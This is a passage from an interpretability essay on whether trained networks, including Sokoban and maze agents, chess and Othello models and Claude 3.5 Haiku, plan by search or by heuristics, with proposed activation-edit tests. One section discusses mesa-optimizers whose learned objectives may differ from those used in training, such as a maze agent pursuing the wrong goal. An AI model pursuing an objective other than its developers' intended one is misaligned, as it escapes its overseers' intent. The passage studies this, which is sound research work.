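For example, in a chain of five nodes, 1–2–3–4–5, the four edges have the coordinates 1, 0.71, −0.71 and −1 along the first of these eigenvectors. Suppose the model is at node 3 and the target is node 5. The edge to node 2 (0.71) is 1.71 away from the target's only edge (−1), while the edge to node 4 (−0.71) is 0.29 away, so the model moves to node 4. It compares the two possible moves without working out what would follow either of them. This makes the method closer to a heuristic than to search, although its distances summarize the whole graph.

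The evidence for this account is correlational. In a model with four attention heads, distances between edges had a correlation of 0.92 with distances on the spectral map. Some heads in the second layer attended mainly to edges at the current node, and others to edges at the target. The researchers also wrote a program that uses the spectral map directly, and it solved 99.32% of the test puzzles. Its close match to the network's accuracy is weak evidence, because any good path-finding method would score nearly 100%. Checking whether the program and the network fail on the same puzzles would be more informative.

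Cohen and colleagues also tested a prediction of their account, that the network needs more numbers in each vector than the graph has edges. A graph with 10 nodes can have up to 45 edges. Networks with 64 or more numbers per vector learned the task, while one with 32 did not. The smaller network did learn when the graphs had at most 25 edges, but not when they had up to 35. These results support the account, although graphs with more edges may also be harder for other reasons.

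To test the account directly, an experimenter could change the vector for an edge on a wrong route so that it lies closest to the target's edges, while leaving the list of connections unchanged. A network that relies on distance should then take the wrong edge, while one that traces connections should not.

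## What edits would tell search apart from a collection of heuristics?

Imagine an agent that solves mazes by looking up a stored route for each one. When it sees a maze, it copies the route into its internal state as arrows on the squares of a grid. A separate part of the agent then moves it in the direction of the arrow on its current square. A researcher could always predict the agent's moves by reading the arrows, and could always send it down another corridor by changing them. Yet the agent never searches, because it doesn't generate alternatives or work out where they lead.

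Redirecting an agent by editing its plan tests how the agent reads the plan, not whether it produced the plan by search. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels from which the final layers read the next move. These channels hold only that one move, and the agent made the intended move in 99.7% of cases. When they edited the channels that hold the boxes' routes, it did so in 86.3% of cases.

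The lookup agent would fail a test of adaptation because changing one arrow doesn't change the others. But it could easily be made to pass if its table stored several routes per maze and it switched to whichever one matched the edited arrow. The earlier steps would then change too, even though the agent still wouldn't work out any consequences.

### One grid, six tests

To find out how a network produces its plan, a researcher has to edit what goes into the plan. Take this small maze:

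| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | open | open | open | open | open |
| Row 2 | start | wall | wall | wall | goal |
| Row 3 | open | wall | wall | wall | open |
| Row 4 | open | open | open | open | open |

The top route takes 6 moves and the bottom route takes 8. Suppose a search agent extends both routes from the start by one move per computation step, for up to 8 steps. It gives each finished route a score of 10 minus the number of moves, and follows the route with the higher score. The top route scores 4 and the bottom route scores 2, so the agent goes up. The lookup agent also goes up, because its table contains the top route. The two agents should respond differently to the changes below. The first five are edits to the agent, and the last is a change to the maze.

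| Change | Search agent | Lookup agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: move the internal goal marker to row 4, column 3 | Goes down and arrives in 4 moves | Goes down only if the table has this layout with this goal |
| Rules of movement: make a left step from column 1 lead to column 5 | Steps left, into the edge of the maze | Goes up |
| Value: subtract 3 from the top route's score | Goes down | Goes up |
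| Best candidate: delete the top route | Makes all 8 moves of the bottom route | Stops, or goes up again |
| Computation: stop after 5 steps | Has no finished route to follow | Goes up |
| Unfamiliar maze: add a wall at row 1, column 4 | Goes down | Has no entry, or uses one for a similar maze and goes up |

The edit to the rules of movement is the most informative because it should make a search agent do something strange. Under the edited rule, a single step to the left reaches the goal, so the agent should walk into the edge of the maze. A heuristic for heading toward the goal or going around walls would not produce that move. The same edit should change nothing when the new rule doesn't help. If the goal were at row 1, column 3, the agent should still take the ordinary route of three moves, because a route across the edge would take four. Damage to the network is unlikely to produce both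 results.

If the agent searches, the size of an edit to a route's score should also matter. Lowering the top route's score from 4 to 3 should have no effect, because 3 is still more than the other route's 2, while lowering it to 1 should send the agent down. But a collection of heuristics might also give two moves different strengths and pick the stronger one. A better test would change a distant consequence, for example by marking the square at row 1, column 5 as a loss of 3 points. A search agent should then lower the top route's score without anyone editing that score directly, and change its first move.

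Heuristics could also explain the results of the other edits. A large lookup table could include the new goal, or a second route to use when the first is missing. If the network needs extra computation steps, that is evidence against a single lookup but not against simple rules that the network applies repeatedly.

Repeating the edits in unfamiliar mazes would close some of these loopholes, because it would be harder to explain all the results by stored responses. This small grid has 380 ways to place a start and a goal, and each of the other 18 squares can be open or a wall. This gives 380 × 2¹⁸, or about 100 million mazes, including some with no solution. A network trained on a million of them could have stored responses for at most 1% of them. It may still have learned general rules, so the test mazes should be ones where plausible rules fail, such as those with a dead end far from the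 first turn.

Varying the type of edit also helps. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of hidden reasoning about chess, applies six types of increasing severity to the same activations, because an effect seen with only one type may come from that edit's side effects.

### A maze agent with a movable goal

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues edited the goal of a maze agent. During training, the agent had learned to find cheese that was always in the top right of the maze. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

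The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network track the position of the cheese. They replaced these channels' activity with activity from other mazes and checked the agent's preferred move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Across 200 mazes, the preferred move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly by encoding where the cheese is, though they also carry some other information.

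Setting just one of the 32,768 activations at this point in the network to 5.5 often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. To measure how well this worked, the researchers multiplied the probabilities of the correct moves along the path to a square and took the nth root:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13 by 13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average probability of 0.647 that each move was correct, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Over a path of ten moves, these averages correspond to about a 1.3% and a 2.6% chance of making no wrong move. Moving the cheese itself worked better than editing the channels, so other parts of the network must also track its location.

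The agent therefore uses an internal representation of where its goal is. It must also somehow turn that location into moves through the corridors, but the edits don't show whether it searches for the route. Because the mazes have no loops, only one path connects any two squares, so the researchers could not remove the best route to see whether the agent found another.

The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict whether the agent would go there, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. This suggests that the agent does not choose between its goals purely by route length, since an agent that did would not need straight-line distance. The agent might still search for a path once it was heading for the cheese.

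To change the strength of the cheese goal, the researchers calculated the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If the agent compared its goals using adjustable values, adding the difference should normally have made it more likely to go to the cheese, unless the cheese's value was already near its limit.

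### How much can simple rules do?

Some networks perform well by using many simple rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The network predicts legal moves with over 99% accuracy.

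The researchers tried to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, trees at most four questions deep explained more than 70% of the variation in the neuron's activity. The network remained accurate when the researchers replaced well-predicted neurons with the trees' outputs, but its performance dropped sharply when they replaced the same neurons with their average activity.

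They also tested whether the neurons implement specific rules. For each square, they chose two patterns of discs that would each make a move there legal, then disabled the neurons for the first pattern. For 48 squares away from the center, the move's score fell by an average of 1.85 when the first pattern made it legal and by 0.68 when the second did. The move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of cases with the first pattern and 7.9% with the second. The neurons therefore have fairly specific roles, but the network must also have other ways to recognize legal moves.

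Legal moves in Othello depend only on the current board, so this network doesn't need to search. Arithmetic is a better test of whether networks use rules rather than a general algorithm, because people learn step-by-step methods for it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models solve problems such as 226 − 68. One neuron is active when the answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range.

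Such rules can together produce an exact answer. Suppose one rule adds 2 to the score of every number from 150 to 180, another adds 2 to numbers ending in 8, and a third adds 2 to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 satisfies all three rules, so it scores 6, and no other number scores more than 4. The model then gives the right answer, 158, without subtracting digit by digit.

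Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons for each arithmetic operation to at least one type of rule. Disabling the neurons for one type lowered accuracy, from 95%, by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied and by less on other problems. Disabling several of the rules that applied to a problem lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number of unrelated ones. The researchers chose the rule types by looking for recognizable patterns, so they may have missed a more unified method. They also note that models that process numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

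A chess or Sokoban network could handle many new positions by combining thousands of familiar rules, including patterns several moves long. Success in a new position, or a successful edit to the network's representation of a future move, would therefore not rule out heuristics.

A network's mistakes might help distinguish search from a collection of heuristics. In Llama3-8B, the relevant neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support on problems the model got wrong than on those it got right, though no fewer of them were involved. If a planning network works similarly, it should fail where its rules give weak or conflicting support, even when the solution is short. If it searches instead, it should fail more often as the number of moves or branches grows.

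### When do local rules amount to search?

*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, an online essay, describes neural networks in general as bags of heuristics. It defines a heuristic as a simple, local function learned from the training data, and notes that later layers use the outputs of earlier ones. It also acknowledges that such a network could still perform some form of search. Any search program consists of simple operations, so finding simple rules inside a network doesn't rule out search by the network as a whole.

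A single rule can solve the small maze above. The goal has the number 0, and every other open square repeatedly takes the lowest number among its neighbors and adds 1. Eventually, the square above the start has 5 and the one below the start has 7, so the agent goes up. The rule uses only neighboring squares, and no part of the agent examines the whole maze. But repeating the rule calculates each square's distance to the goal, and the agent uses these distances to choose a move. This is a form of breadth-first search, which explores all squares one step from the goal, then all squares two steps away, and so on.

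This agent would respond correctly to a new goal or a blocked square because it repeatedly applies the same rule to its own intermediate results, which the lookup agent does not do. The shortest-path network that Cohen and colleagues studied seems to compare learned distances, so it may fall between the two.

The Sokoban network appears to search for routes for individual boxes, if search means generating, evaluating and selecting sequences of actions. It extends possible routes, removes those that run into walls, and suppresses weaker alternatives. Bush and colleagues likewise concluded that its planning resembles a parallel search from both ends of the route. Local rules produce this behavior, but the network's response to edits depends on the results of applying those rules. It is unknown whether the network also compares complete solutions for all four boxes.

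### Is the Sokoban network an optimizer?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer by its internal workings. An optimizer has to search through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Producing good results isn't enough. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the optimizing.

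Training is also a form of optimization, because it adjusts the network's weights to improve performance. If the trained network is itself an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer. This matters for safety because the network's objective may differ from the one its developers used in training. Behavior alone can't show whether a network has learned a different objective. The maze agent often heads for the top-right corner as if it had learned the wrong goal, but a few rules favoring moves up and to the right might produce the same behavior.

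Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer. They list four components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a model of how actions change them, a way to decide which states to explore, and a way to value the resulting plans. They say that parts of the network correspond to all four, and that the strength of activity in the path channels serves as the value.

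The researchers also found path channels and the kernels that extend them in four other networks they trained from different random starting weights. Most of these networks also had the winner-takes-all pattern. This makes it less likely that the mechanism is an accident of one training run, although the researchers compared only channels and weights and did not repeat the edits.

The evidence for search is good, but the evidence for an explicit objective is weaker, because the activity proposed to represent value is the same activity that marks the route. On a narrower reading, the network optimizes routes for individual boxes, and its preference for reaching targets is built into the weights. On an even narrower reading, it develops possible routes in parallel and keeps the first strong one it completes.

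Writing a false target into the network would help test the broader claim. If the network represents its objective separately from how it builds routes, the routes should grow toward the false target and still avoid obstacles. The team's 2024 edits to the agent's next target rarely worked, but they relied on probes that predicted the agent's choice, so they may have missed the representation of the targets themselves.

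Calling the Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer would not establish how it would behave in new situations. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. The network's unexplained changes of plan suggest that it does not pursue its targets consistently.

### How a matching algorithm can mislead

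Suppose a researcher wants to show that a network uses a particular search algorithm. The algorithm has variables, such as the score of the top route in the maze above. The researcher looks for a mapping φ that turns the network's activations h into a form in which one part stands for that variable. The edit is

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with that part replaced)

where the new part comes from a run on another input and φ⁻¹ turns the result back into activations. If the network's output then changes in the same way as the algorithm's, the researcher has evidence that the network implements the algorithm. This approach is called *causal abstraction*.

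Its weakness is that the match between algorithm and network can come from φ rather than from the network's own computation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task can, under certain assumptions, be matched to any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can still lead to any of the possible outputs.

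This could happen with the lookup agent. A sufficiently complex mapping could decode the maze from the agent's state, calculate the lengths of both routes, and output them as if they were scores the agent had stored. If the researcher lowered the top route's score, φ⁻¹ could write arrows for the bottom route into the agent's state. The agent would then respond exactly as search predicts, even though the search took place in the mapping.

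Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in real networks. One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Using complex mappings, they matched an algorithm for this task almost perfectly to language models with random weights. They could also match it to small trained models that had never learned the task.

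The mappings worked less well on names that the researchers had not used to fit them. Researchers should therefore test mappings on new examples, preferably ones that differ in more than their labels. In a maze study, a researcher could fit the mapping on some layouts and test it on others, and also try it on an untrained network and a lookup agent. If the search algorithm fits those two as well as it fits the trained network, the fit is no evidence of search.

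Restricting φ to simple functions also helps. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear mappings, the quality of the match followed the language model's ability much more closely, though it sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy. They recommend linear mappings only when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that no one has yet found a causal variable that a large pretrained language model represents nonlinearly. But small recurrent networks can store sequences nonlinearly, so a linear search could miss a real algorithm.

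Most of the plan edits described so far change single channels or add fixed directions, so the editing method is unlikely to be doing the planning itself. But several simple algorithms may fit the same results, so researchers still need edits whose effects would differ depending on which algorithm the network uses.

### Which tests have the networks passed?

The table applies the six tests from the small maze to some of the main networks. For Claude, the "goal" is the word at the end of the line. "Partly" means the effect appeared only in some cases or has a simpler explanation, and "not tested" means the researchers report no such experiment.

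| Network | Goal | Rules of movement or map | Value of one candidate | Best candidate removed | Amount of computation | Unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | Mostly failed: about 5% success with probes for the next target | Passed in one level: the plan went through a wall | Partly: the route that connected sooner and more strongly won | Partly: the agent took the longer route, but the edit also wrote its first square | Passed: longer corridors needed more thinking steps | Partly: solved some larger boards |
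| Leela Chess Zero | Not tested | Partly: cutting connections that follow a piece's moves made the best move less likely | Partly: damage to a later move made the first move less likely | Partly: the other line became more likely | Partly: fewer layers gave weaker play | Not tested |
| Maze agent | Partly: reached some edited locations | Not tested | Partly: worked in one direction | Impossible: only one route | Not tested | Partly: reached the cheese in 71% of selected mazes |
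| Claude 3.5 Haiku, writing rhymes | Passed: 73% of lines ended in "green" in one couplet | Not tested | Not tested | Partly: "habit" replaced "rabbit" when the rest of the line was fixed | Not tested | Not tested |
| Transformer trained on trees | Not tested | Not tested | Impossible: only one route | Impossible: only one route | Partly: its reach matches its number of layers | Passed on new trees of the same size |
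| Maze transformers Stan and Terry | Not tested | Partly: adding a connection worked in 35% of cases in Stan | Not tested | Failed in Stan, which could not solve these mazes unedited | Not tested | Failed in Stan when the input listed an extra connection |
| Shortest-path transformer | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Passed on new graphs of the same sizes |
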